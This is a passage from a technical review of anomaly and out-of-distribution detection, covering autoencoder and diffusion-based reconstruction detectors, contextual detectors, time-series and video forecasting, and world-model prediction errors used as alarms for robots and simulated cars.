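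They trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional data, with 100 points per cluster or curve and usually with layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units. With ReLU units and a single cluster, the reconstruction error was lower in a region well outside the data than in much of the area the normal points occupied. With two clusters, the network also reconstructed points in the empty space between them. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, mostly prevented low error far from the data, but the error in a band between the two clusters was still lower than for many normal points. Sigmoid units also make deep networks hard to train.

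Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder to compress images of handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s into a two-number code. They then decoded points from across the plane of possible codes and measured the reconstruction error of the resulting images. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. Another network, trained on 0s and 1s, produced a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any training digit was 1.61.

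These pictures came from a deliberate search, so the experiment shows that the blind spots exist but not how often a real input would fall into one. Some low-error regions were harmless, such as one containing slanted 1s, which a user would want the detector to accept. The blind spots depended on the choice of digits and the random seed, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next.

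### Whether a smaller bottleneck is the cure

Cai and colleagues think that much of the trouble comes from codes that are too large. They prove that a network can't copy every input if the code has fewer than half as many numbers as the layer before it. In their account, the ideal code has room for all the information in normal images and none for the information in lesions. They varied the code's length on two sets of chest X-rays and two sets of brain scans, with these AUROCs:

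| Numbers in the code | RSNA chest X-rays | VinDr-CXR chest X-rays | Brain Tumor scans | BraTS2021 brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Shrinking the code clearly helped on chest X-rays. But the best size for them, 4, was a poor choice for the Brain Tumor scans, and a code of one number ranked those scans worse than guessing. The best size is known only because the test images included abnormal ones, so a builder with only normal images could easily choose the wrong size.

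Bouman and Heskes encoded their digits in just two numbers to rule out copying, but the blind spots remained. I think the two results are compatible, because a small code prevents the network from rebuilding every input, but the network can still rebuild whatever the decoder can produce, including pictures unlike any training example.

In a harder case from particle physics, the CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, trained an autoencoder on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that follow a collision, and tested it on hypothetical jets that contain invisible dark matter. Eight numbers described each jet. With a code of six numbers, the AUROC was close to 0.5, and smaller codes, down to two numbers, did no better. The AUROC had risen early in training and then fallen back as the network got better at rebuilding ordinary jets, so the reconstruction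 error alone would not have revealed the decline.

The CMS remedy gives the network a reason not to rebuild everything. It treats the reconstruction error E(x) as defining a probability distribution,

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Ω

where Ω is whatever number makes the total probability 1. Low error in one region now means high probability there, and since the total is fixed, the error can't be low everywhere. During training, the method draws samples from this distribution and adjusts the network until they resemble the real jets. The resulting detector separated the hypothetical jets well, even when every hidden layer was wider than the input and there was no bottleneck at all. However, its error is now surprise plus a constant, so it also takes on the weaknesses of density scores.

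A bottleneck therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) also cites reports that autoencoders with skip connections, which carry information around the bottleneck, detect image anomalies better than those without.

### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model has a bottleneck that the builder can adjust after training. The detector mixes an input x with random Gaussian noise ε,

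x_t = α_t·x + β_t·ε

and asks the model to recover x. With a little noise, most of the input survives. With a lot, almost nothing does, and the model invents a new image of the normal kind.

Graham and colleagues rebuild each image from 100 noise levels, so they don't have to choose one. They compare each reconstruction with the original by squared error and by a perceptual measure, the distance between the activations that the two images produce in another network. They standardise each measurement against normal validation images, then average them.

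For a model trained on CIFAR-10, this method detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.032 for a plain autoencoder. Most of the improvement came from the perceptual measure, since squared error alone reached only 0.402. But squared error did better on celebrity faces, scoring 0.703 to the perceptual measure's 0.505, so neither is a safe choice alone.

The advantage was smaller on medical scans, where the task was to tell one of six kinds, such as hand X-rays or head CTs, from the other five. The diffusion detector scored at least 0.993 on every kind, but the plain autoencoder scored between 0.895 and 0.994 on the smaller images. The autoencoder may be good enough for catching misfiled scans. It also needs far less computation, since the diffusion detector runs its model 5,050 times to make 100 reconstructions. Making only 25 reduces this to 1,225 runs and lowers AUROC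 by about 0.6 points on average.

### Why easy inputs get low errors

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain why squared error can rank inputs the wrong way round even if the denoiser is perfect. Given a noisy input, the denoiser with the lowest squared error returns the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. Let D_p be this denoiser for normal data and D_q the one for OOD data. The detector has only D_p. Its average error on OOD inputs splits into two parts:

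E_q‖x − D_p‖² = E_q‖x − D_q‖² + E_q‖D_q − D_p‖²

There is no cross term because D_q is the average of the possible OOD inputs, so the deviations from it cancel. Subtracting the average error on normal inputs gives

error gap = (E_q‖x − D_q‖² − E_p‖x − D_p‖²) + E_q‖D_q − D_p‖²

The bracket compares how hard in-distribution and OOD inputs are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser. It is negative when OOD inputs are easier. The last term measures the mismatch between the two denoisers and is never negative. Detection by squared error works on average only if this mismatch is larger than any amount by which OOD inputs are easier to denoise.

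For example, let normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let OOD inputs follow one with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and add noise with variance 1. The ideal denoiser for normal data multiplies the noisy value by 0.5, and the ideal denoiser for OOD data multiplies it by 0.2. Their average errors on their own data are 0.5 and 0.2, so the bracket is −0.3. The mismatch is (0.5 − 0.2)² × 1.25, or about 0.11. The gap is therefore about −0.19, so the OOD inputs have lower reconstruction error on average than the normal ones.

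Javid and colleagues checked this on models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the OOD data. They trained another denoiser on house numbers to estimate both terms. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the house numbers' advantage in ease of denoising, depending on the model and the noise level. These two pairs were the most strongly reversed in their benchmark, so results may be better for other pairs. Likelihood fails in a similar way, with entropy in place of ease of denoising.

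The problem also occurs with molecular data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) studied proteins bound to small molecules. Their diffusion model's likelihood misclassified one unfamiliar group of proteins, whose interactions were simple, as familiar. Adding 18 measurements of the path each complex takes between data and noise corrected the mistake.

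### Adding the sensitivity of internal features

Suppose normal values are always −1 or 1, and an OOD value is 0. Heavy noise makes the two normal values hard to distinguish, so the denoiser outputs a value near 0. Its error is then small for the OOD value and about 1 for both normal values. Under light noise, the denoiser usually recovers the correct normal value, so the OOD value has the larger error, as it should. Javid and colleagues prove a general version of this result for normal data on two parallel sheets and OOD data midway between them.

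Near the midpoint between the two sheets, a small change to the noisy input shifts the denoiser's output towards one sheet or the other, so the output is unusually sensitive there. Reconstruction error doesn't capture this sensitivity. Their detector, DUO, measures it at an internal layer, because later layers can cancel it out. DUO nudges the noisy input in 32 random directions, records how the layer's activations change, and adds up the strength of the three largest patterns of change. The final score is a weighted average of this sensitivity and the reconstruction error, both standardised on normal data.

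DUO is tuned without OOD examples. It uses the layer that best separates normal images from rotated or upside-down copies of them, and it sets the weight from normal data too. Across 12 pairs of image collections, DUO's AUROC averaged 0.897, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, the strongest earlier detector. DUO took 0.28 seconds per image, while EigenScore took 9.48.

DUO's results on some datasets were weaker than its average suggests. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it scored 0.839 on house numbers, 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.544 on celebrity faces, where an older method reached 0.887. DUO also needs a diffusion model trained on the normal data, which may not be feasible when such data are scarce.

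*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) tests the model's consistency instead of the size of its error. It flips or rotates the noisy input, runs the model, reverses the flip or rotation on the output, and compares the result with the output for the unchanged input. The two should agree on normal data that look much the same when flipped or rotated, and may disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The method averaged 0.784 in the comparison by Javid and colleagues.

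### When reconstruction works

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) states that for detection to succeed, the network's possible outputs should cover the normal data and as little else as possible. A network that can output too much also reconstructs anomalies and misses them, while one that can output too little reconstructs some normal inputs badly and raises false alarms.

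A linear network can't meet this condition when the normal data come in several kinds. Suppose one kind lies along the x-axis and another along the y-axis. A linear network that rebuilds (5,0,0) and (0,5,0) must also rebuild their sum, (5,5,0), which belongs to neither kind. It can still detect (5,0,3), which lies off the xy-plane. A non-linear network can learn to rebuild points on the two axes but not the rest of the plane, though ordinary training doesn't favor this.

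Their training method, push and pull, supplies that pressure with altered copies of normal inputs. Let s be a normal input, s̃ an altered copy and ŝ the network's output when it receives the copy. The added loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

where d is a distance and α sets the strength of the push. The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, and the second pushes it away from the altered copy. If the copy is 2 units from the original and α is 1, a network that simply copies its input has a loss of 4, and one that restores the original has a loss of 0. A further step, nested carving, freezes the trained network and trains a second autoencoder on its codes in the same way.

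Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4s, 5s and 7s, using the other handwritten digits as anomalies. The original design, with its two-number code, had an AUROC of 0.866, so it worked passably on real digits despite its blind spots. A nine-number code raised this to 0.893, which suggests that the two-number code was too small. Push and pull alone raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.897, but the full method with nested carving, masking and a sparsity penalty reached 0.929.

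The gains were much larger for damaged photographs. The table gives the average AUROC for distinguishing them from clean ones, with a VAE for comparison.

| Damage | Plain autoencoder | VAE | Push and pull | With nested carving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| All 16 tests | 0.504 | 0.452 | 0.929 | 0.941 |

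The two ordinary models failed for different reasons. The plain autoencoder rebuilt both clean and blurred photographs almost perfectly, so its error barely distinguished them. The VAE lost fine detail, which blurred photographs don't have, so its squared error was nearly nine times lower on the most blurred photographs than on clean ones.

The altered copies used in training included artificial blur and noise but no rain or underwater scenes, so the method can extend to types of damage absent from training. However, its guarantee covers only alterations close to those used in training. The method also helped less with unfamiliar objects. When one CIFAR-10 category was normal and the other nine were anomalies, its AUROC averaged 0.717, compared with 0.696 for the best earlier method. The researchers had used some anomalies to choose which version of the network to keep.

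### Checks before trusting the score

Bouman and Heskes recommend looking for blind spots by decoding many codes and scoring how well the network rebuilds the results. A grid of codes is enough when each code has two numbers. For longer codes, they suggest an optimisation that searches for low error. Someone then has to inspect any results that the network rebuilds better than normal data, since some of them will be normal.

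A useful test for sensor readings and tables of numbers is to multiply normal inputs by 10 or 100 and check that the error rises. If it doesn't, the detector has the same fault as the one in the diagonal example, and limits on the allowed range of inputs or codes will catch the worst cases. The equivalent test for images uses inputs that are too easy to reconstruct, such as blurred, faded or blank versions of normal pictures. If their errors fall below those of the originals, the detector will probably accept other simple images as normal.

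Training the same network from several random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. Requiring the networks to agree, as in the search for unusual stars, reduces false alarms but still misses any anomaly that all of them reconstruct well. The builder should also track AUROC on stand-in anomalies during training, because the CMS detector got worse while its reconstruction error was still improving. Rotated images can serve as stand-ins if orientation matters in the normal data.

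Reconstruction error on normal inputs needs to be measured separately for each group, because a network with too little capacity may reconstruct common kinds of input well and a rare kind badly, with little effect on the overall average. In a hospital, the rare kind could be children's X-rays, and most of the detector's false alarms would then involve that small group of patients.

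## Judging an input against its context

A detector that compares a child's X-ray only with those of other children won't flag it just because most patients are adults. The same approach helps wherever what is normal depends on circumstances, as the normal temperature depends on the season. However, the builder has to decide which circumstances count, and a poor choice can hide the anomalies the detector is meant to catch.

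### Predicting behaviour from context

*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) divides the variables that describe an input into contextual and behavioural attributes. The contextual attributes, such as date or location, determine which values of the behavioural attributes, such as temperature or rainfall, are normal. If c is the context and y the behaviour, the detector learns p(y|c) from normal data and flags an input when −log p(y|c) is above the threshold.

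Suppose a weather station's readings average 12°C over the year with a standard deviation of 9, and 2°C in January with a standard deviation of 4. It records 25°C in January. If both distributions are Gaussian, the surprise exceeds that of the most likely value by half the squared number of standard deviations:

- whole year: (25 − 12)/9 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations, or about 1.0 nats
- January: (25 − 2)/4 = 5.75 standard deviations, or about 16.5 nats

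A reading of 25°C looks ordinary under the yearly model, where its density is about a third of the peak, but under the January model its density is only about one fifteen-millionth of the peak.

Leaving out the context can also cause false alarms. Chandola and colleagues describe a shopper who usually spends $100 a week but $1,000 in Christmas week. A detector that ignores the date must either flag every Christmas week or miss a $1,000 week in July.

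A joint model of all the variables does not solve this problem. By the chain rule,

−log p(c, y) = −log p(c) − log p(y|c)

so its score also includes the rarity of the context. Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*, show the effect with simulated heights of girls, most of them young. Standard detectors trained on age and height together missed girls who were too tall or too short for their age. They also flagged girls of normal height whose ages were rare in the data.

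Song, Wu and colleagues (2007) warn in *Conditional Anomaly Detection* that people soon stop using software that reports too many unremarkable points. In their method, the user specifies which variables can indicate an anomaly (the behaviour) and which only influence those variables (the context). The method then clusters contexts and behaviours separately and learns how probable each behaviour cluster is for each context cluster.

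Bindini and colleagues compared contextual and ordinary detectors on five public datasets, including measurements of shellfish, concrete and yachts. They shifted the behavioural value in 2% to 10% of the records and left the context unchanged. The table shows results averaged over the five datasets. The precision–recall area is higher when more of the top-ranked records are real anomalies.

| Detector | AUROC | Precision–recall area |
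|---|---|---|
| Predicts mean and spread from context | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Predicts mean from context, fixed spread | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Linear prediction from context, fixed spread | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Isolation Forest, all variables together | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Local Outlier Factor, all variables together | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Histogram-based score, all variables together | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Even a linear prediction with a fixed spread did far better than the three ordinary detectors, so it is worth trying before anything more elaborate. However, the test favours contextual methods, because the artificial anomalies changed only the variable that these methods check.

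### Choosing what counts as context

A variable belongs in the context if it changes what is normal but would not justify an alarm by itself. For example, Bindini and colleagues judge the width of a patient's aorta given the patient's age, sex, height and weight. What is being judged can also be a decision. *Conditional outlier detection for clinical alerting* (2010) looks for unusual choices in the care of heart-surgery patients, given each patient's records.

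The context should not include anything that the fault changes. Suppose a blocked vent raises both a machine's temperature and its fan speed. A detector that treats fan speed as context will predict a high temperature whenever the fan runs fast, so it will miss the fault.

Leaving out a relevant variable is just as harmful. *Out of Context* (Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camera in a museum gallery. At night, a guard on patrol is normal and a stranger is not. During opening hours, a kneeling guard is suspicious, but a kneeling visitor is not. The detector can read the time from a clock, but it has to infer from the image who the person is, and may get this wrong.

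If an input's context is unknown, the builder might have the detector compare the input with every possible context and keep the best fit. Wilkinghoff and colleagues point out that this hides anomalies. For example, the detector would accept an undated 25°C reading from January because that temperature is normal in July. Keeping the worst fit instead would flag every warm day in July, because the same temperature would be abnormal in January.

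They recommend inferring the context from other evidence, e. One way to do this is to weight each context by its probability:

p(y|e) = Σ_c p(y|c) · p(c|e)

Suppose a heart rate of 150 has a density of 0.02 during exercise and 0.00001 at rest. The surprise is about 3.9 nats if a motion sensor implies a 99% chance that the patient is exercising, and about 8.5 nats if it implies a 1% chance.

Similar past cases can also supply the context. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents a method for identifying which sensor caused an anomaly by comparing current readings with past normal ones. The method wrongly flagged several sensors when the past readings were chosen at random, but it pointed to a single sensor when they came from periods in which the unaffected sensors had similar values.

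### Allowing for noisy and rare contexts

In the earlier thermometer example, the same 6-degree error was less surprising at a noisy hour. If the model predicts a mean μ(c) and a standard deviation σ(c), and z = (y − μ(c))/σ(c), the surprise is z²/2 + log σ(c) + 0.92 nats. But the log σ(c) term, which was constant earlier and now varies with the context, raises the surprise of every reading from a noisy context. Suppose σ is 0.1 at night and 10 during the day. A night reading three standard deviations from its prediction has a surprise of 3.12 nats, while a day reading that matches its prediction exactly has 3.22, so raw surprise ranks the normal reading as more suspicious.

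The usual correction divides the error by the predicted spread and uses the absolute value of the result, z, as the score. Another takes the surprise and subtracts the predicted entropy, which is the average surprise under the model's prediction for that context. For a Gaussian, this gives z²/2 − ½, so both corrections rank readings in the same order.

Subtracting entropy also works for categories or words in a prompt, where there is no error to divide. If 1,000 outcomes are equally likely, each has a surprise of 6.9 nats, but the entropy is also 6.9 nats, so the corrected score is 0. If there are only two outcomes, with probabilities of 1% and 99%, the unlikely one has a lower surprise of 4.6 nats but a higher corrected score of about 4.5. The correction can't make an unpredictable context informative, though, since all 1,000 equally likely outcomes score 0.

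The benefit of predicting the spread depends on how much the noise varies. Predicting the spread raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.57 to 0.88 on the yacht data, but only from 0.64 to 0.65 on the shellfish data.

A model can also be wrong about what is normal in a context that it has rarely or never seen. Overweight children, for instance, may be missing from the data on healthy aortas. The detector by Bindini and colleagues therefore computes a range of plausible values for z, which widens where training examples are scarce. When it skipped the 5% of records with the widest ranges, its AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.92 on the concrete data and from 0.97 to 1.00 on the yacht data. Skipping the 5% with the most unusual contexts did not help on either dataset. These records came from the same datasets as the training data, so the experiment tests sparsely sampled contexts more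 than new ones.

### Forecasting sensor readings

In a time series, the context is usually the recent past. A forecasting model predicts the next few readings from the last m, and *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) defines the score as the mean squared error of those predictions.

The builder has to choose m, the number of previous readings used for each prediction. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) removes any regular seasonal pattern, then uses the previous 50 readings. This accounts for the season without requiring a whole year of history for every prediction.

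A forecaster that uses a short history adapts quickly to both legitimate changes and faults. Suppose it predicts the average of the last ten readings, and a sensor that normally reads 10 sticks at 20. The first wrong reading has an error of 10 and the second an error of 9, because the history now includes one wrong reading. After ten wrong readings, the forecaster predicts 20 and the error is 0. When the sensor recovers, the error jumps back to 10. A history of 100 readings would keep the error above zero for ten times as long but would also adapt more slowly to legitimate changes.

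Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found this pattern with a much more capable forecaster, TimesFM, a large model pretrained on time series from many fields. Without training it further, they used it to predict the next 32 readings from the previous 100 on 51 channels of data from a water treatment plant. The error rose sharply when an anomalous period began and again when it ended, but was close to zero in between.

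They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalous readings caught. The forecaster's F1 was close to zero, which is odd because they chose the threshold that maximised F1 on the test data, and even random anomaly scores reached an F1 of 0.218. The error curve is more convincing evidence that the forecaster failed.

Reconstruction error from principal component analysis, a much simpler method, reached an F1 of 0.833. It fits one fixed model to all the normal data, so a long fault stays unusual for as long as it lasts. The comparison covered only one forecaster at one plant, but a builder who expects long faults should run a fixed model alongside any forecaster. Adding up small errors over time can also help detect slow faults if the forecaster hasn't already adapted to them.

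A brief anomaly can cause prediction errors after it ends. Suppose a forecaster predicts the average of the last ten readings, and it receives a single reading of 110 among readings of 10. Its next ten predictions are all 20, so ten normal readings in a row have an error of 10. Replacing the bad reading with its predicted value would prevent this, but it would also stop the forecaster from adapting to a permanent, harmless change. *Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (2025) therefore trains forecasters to distinguish anomalies that will affect future readings from those that won't.

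The history can also contain an anomaly from the start. *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)* (2026) describes a detector that learns what is normal from the opening frames of a video. In one test video, a robbery was already under way in the first frame, so the detector treated it as normal.

Training data can contain unnoticed anomalies too. *AdaTrendLike* (2026) tested how much this matters by adding 10% to 50% of the abnormal test samples to the training data. Sudden spikes had little effect. Smooth, gradual anomalies did more harm because the model learned to treat some of them as normal variation.

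### Predicting the next video frame

A video detector can use the last few frames as context and flag events that make the next frame hard to predict. A world model for a robot usually takes the robot's actions as context too, but a detector for a fixed surveillance camera has only the images.

In *Forward Consistency Learning with Gated Context Aggregation for Video Anomaly Detection*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a small network on normal footage to predict the next frame and the frame four ahead from the last four or eight frames. Some anomalies look normal at first and diverge later, so the score is a weighted sum of the two prediction errors. Detection was worst when both predictions were for the next frame.

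A powerful predictor can predict anomalies too well, just as an autoencoder can rebuild them too well. In *Video Anomaly Detection with Semantics-Aware Information Bottleneck*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by passing the network's internal features through narrow filters trained on normal footage. Their detector also uses a vision-language model to describe the recent frames in words, and predicts a numerical version of that description along with the next frame. The table compares the AUROC of both detectors with that of a frame predictor from 2018.

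| Footage | 2018 predictor | Lyu and colleagues | Li, Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 0.954 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| CUHK Avenue | 0.851 | 0.901 | 0.916 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.728 | 0.762 | 0.834 |

ShanghaiTech is the hardest of the three, with 13 different scenes and anomalies such as fighting or cycling in a pedestrian area. The second detector scored 0.713 there using appearance alone and 0.790 using descriptions alone. Adding descriptions to appearance raised the score to 0.811, and adding motion raised it to 0.834, so much of the improvement came from predicting what was happening as well as what the pixels would look like. Replacing the narrow filters with an ordinary network layer lowered the score to 0.801, so preventing the network from predicting too well also helped.

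The descriptions were less useful on Avenue and Ped2, where they had 10% and 20% of the weight in the score, compared with 80% on ShanghaiTech. Lyu and colleagues chose the weights for each dataset by comparing AUROC on the benchmarks, which a builder with only normal footage cannot do.

Averaging the error over the whole frame can hide small objects. In one ShanghaiTech video, the detector by Li, Dang and colleagues gave a cyclist a high score at first, but the score fell to zero as the cyclist rode away and became smaller in the frame. If an object fills 0.1% of the frame, averaging divides the error there by 1,000. Lyu and colleagues instead divide the frame into patches of several sizes and use the largest error at each size.

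Their final score has a different problem in live use. It rescales the errors using the smallest and largest values, but the largest error is not available in advance.

### Finding objects in the wrong scene

In a photograph, the context of an object is everything around it. A simple way to judge whether two objects belong together is to count how often they appear in the same pictures. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, use normalised pointwise mutual information:

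NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

where p(i) is the share of pictures that contain object i and p(i, j) is the share that contain both objects. The value is positive if the pair appears together more often than chance would predict and negative if less often. Suppose 200 of 100,000 pictures contain a toaster, 1,500 contain a microwave, and 60 contain both. Chance would predict three pictures with both, and the NPMI is about 0.40. If 10,000 pictures contain a car but only five contain a car and a toaster, the NPMI for that pair is about −0.14.

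A detector based on such counts first has to recognise the objects, which is harder in unusual surroundings. Gairola and colleagues tested five families of recognition models on everyday photographs and found that they scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower when an object appeared among unusual neighbours. The drop was smaller for larger models but did not disappear. A recogniser may therefore miss or mislabel an object because it is out of place, and the detector then has nothing unusual to flag.

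Counts also leave out an object's position and apparent size. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to train models that use this information too. They used an image generator to replace one object in each of 97,722 photographs with an object of a randomly chosen kind. Three large vision-language models then judged whether the new object's location, size and neighbours made sense. An object that failed any of these checks counted as out of context. The models agreed on whether the object was out of context in 73,929 images, and in a sample of 1,000 of these, their answer matched human judgement 95% of the time.

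Yang and colleagues then trained three small models, one for each criterion, to reproduce the judgements of one of the large models. The table gives the small models' accuracy on altered images and on 2,000 original photographs, in which the researchers assumed every object belonged.

| Criterion | Altered images | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 65.9% | 83.2% |
| Location | 75.4% | 91.4% |
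| Neighbours | 79.9% | 87.0% |

On the original photographs, every error is a false alarm. The size model alone would wrongly flag 16.8% of these objects. A detector that flagged an object whenever any of the three models did would have a false alarm rate between 16.8% and 38.4%, depending on how often the models' errors coincide.

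## Using the prediction errors of world models as an alarm

When a robot turns left, everything in its camera's view shifts right, and a detector that doesn't account for the turn would score the shift as surprising. A world model that takes the robot's actions as context can predict the shift. A large prediction error then suggests that something other than the robot's movement has changed.

### From camera frames to an error

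Many recent world models predict a representation of the next frame instead of its pixels. Computing the surprise takes four steps:

1. An encoder f turns the recent frames into a representation.
2. A predictor p takes this representation and the action a, and outputs a predicted representation of the next frame.
3. When the next frame arrives, the encoder turns it into a representation too.
4. The detector measures the distance d between the two.

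surprise = d(p(f(past frames), a), f(new frame))

If the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and the new frame's representation is (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), the mean absolute difference is 0.1. Some detectors use squared error instead.

A world model that predicts pixels has to predict every leaf in a field, while one that predicts an encoder's representations can ignore such detail. Khan (2026), in *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, trained a small model of the second kind on about 31,000 frames from farm robots. The test clips contained a sudden jump to another place, a reversal of time, a jump in brightness or a swap of colours. The model's prediction error was on average 0.067 higher on these clips than on unaltered ones. Khan then enlarged the predictor during training and pulled the representation of each image towards that of its depth map, which raised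 the gap to 0.120. The gap is not divided by the spread of the scores, so a wider gap need not mean fewer false alarms. The alterations were also abrupt, and a slow fault would be harder to catch.

### Alarms on robots and simulated cars

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, use prediction error to decide when a robot should start learning again. Their robots run DreamerV3, which learns a world model together with a policy, the rule that chooses actions. At each step the model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards, where the reward measures how well the robot is doing its task. The error for one sensor variable x is

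e = (1/15) · Σ |x̂ − x|

summed over the 15 steps, and the detector averages it over all the variables. It raises an alarm when this average or the reward error is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean. The alarm starts retraining on new data only.

They tested this on a simulated walking figure, a simulated four-legged robot and a physical model car, and changed something about each one partway through. When they halved the gear ratio of one of the walker's joints, the reward error rose at once, and the figure was mostly walking again within two minutes of simulated time. When they cut the motors in one of the four-legged robot's hind legs to a third of their speed, it took about four minutes on average to recover, although one run never did. When they moved the car's controller from simulation to the real vehicle, the observation error surged before the reward fell, so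 it gave an earlier warning than the reward did.

Averaging the error over all variables nearly hid one change. Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the car's rear wheels, and the car began to spin out in corners, which lowered its reward by about 20%. The error in predicting its rate of turn rose sharply, but the average barely moved. If one of 20 variables has five times its usual error, the average rises by only 20%. Monitoring each variable separately would avoid this problem but create more chances for a false alarm.

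All of these changes were deliberate. The paper reports how well the robots recovered, but not how often the alarm sounded when nothing was wrong. Retraining is also risky, because a robot has to repeat a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. Domberg and Schildbach accept that this usually rules the method out where safety matters.

A robot can instead ignore the sensor that caused the surprise. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, also use DreamerV3, which keeps a probability distribution over a hidden state z that summarises the situation. Let h be the history and x the new observation. Their score compares the distribution after the observation with the one before it:

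surprise = KL(q(z|h, x) ‖ p(z|h))

An observation that leaves the distribution unchanged scores 0. One that moves it from N(0,1) to N(2,1) scores 2 nats.

For an agent with several sensors, the method aims to keep the set of sensors that gives the lowest surprise. Trying every set takes twice as long with each extra sensor, so the method ranks the sensors by surprise instead, with similar results. The model is also trained with random sensors hidden, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself cause surprise. The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to five sensors corrupted by noise, glare, flicker or delay and at least one always working. As more sensors were corrupted, the ordinary agent's score often fell to near zero or below, while the new method's fell only slightly in most cases.

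Choosing the least surprising sensors may cause a system to miss a real hazard. If only one camera captures a pedestrian stepping into the road, that camera may produce the highest surprise, and the method may drop it. Zollicoffer and colleagues recognise that an agent can't know which data are noise, and their method lets a builder mark some sensors as required. However, they tested it with corrupted sensors, not with rare but real hazards.

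An agent with one camera has no other sensor to use when a frame is corrupted. The method rejects a frame if its reconstruction error is five standard deviations above normal, and the agent acts on the world model's predictions until the method accepts another frame. In a four-lane driving task, this scored higher than three alternatives under every kind of noise tested. On Cosmos, a large video-generating world model, rejecting bad frames raised a standard measure of the generated video's quality from 0.755 to 0.810 when 75% of the input frames were corrupted. The predictions become less accurate the longer the agent relies on them, so the method suits short interruptions better than permanent camera failure.

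### Scoring a prediction before the outcome arrives

The alarms described so far compare a prediction with what happened, so they come too late to stop the action. A planner needs a warning before it acts, because it uses the world model to predict the results of many possible action sequences and may choose one that looks good only because the prediction is wrong.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add a penalty for unfamiliar states. They train a VAE on the representations in the world model's training data and have it rebuild each state that the world model predicts. The cost of a plan is

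cost = distance of the final state from the goal + w · (sum of reconstruction errors)

Suppose plan A ends 1 unit from the goal with errors that sum to 8, and plan B ends 2 units away with errors that sum to 2. With w = 0.25, the penalized distances are 3 and 2.5, so the planner picks B. It would have picked A without the penalty.

They tested this in simulations of a robot arm that moves loose particles, a rope or a cloth, with deliberately small training sets. The table shows how much each weight changed the average distance between the final arrangement and the goal, compared with planning without the penalty. A minus sign means the final arrangement was closer to the goal.

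| Weight w | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

The penalty improved the results for rope and cloth at every weight. Its effect on the particles was small, and the lowest weight made their result worse. Each figure comes from only five scenes, which may explain why the cloth results are erratic. Too large a weight can also make the planner neglect the goal, and any weight makes it less likely to try unfamiliar states that would have been useful.

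In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) tried to detect the bad predictions themselves. They took real pairs of consecutive states, added noise to the second, and trained a network to point from the noisy state back towards states that could follow the first. The score for a world model's prediction is the length of the correction the network gives it. In two simulated navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, this score reached AUROCs of 0.801 and 0.691, compared with 0.648 and 0.631 for a simple Gaussian. Half of all predictions counted as bad, because the threshold was the median error, so the figures don't show how well the method would find rare, serious mistakes.

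Giving the network the action didn't help (0.799 on Wall). A separate test of whether the predicted change matched the action scored 0.490, no better than guessing. Alrasheed and colleagues suggest that this is because the world model had used the action to make its predictions, so even the wrong ones were consistent with the action. Their score also can't detect a prediction that is wrong but possible, such as one that places the agent in the corridor next to the correct one.

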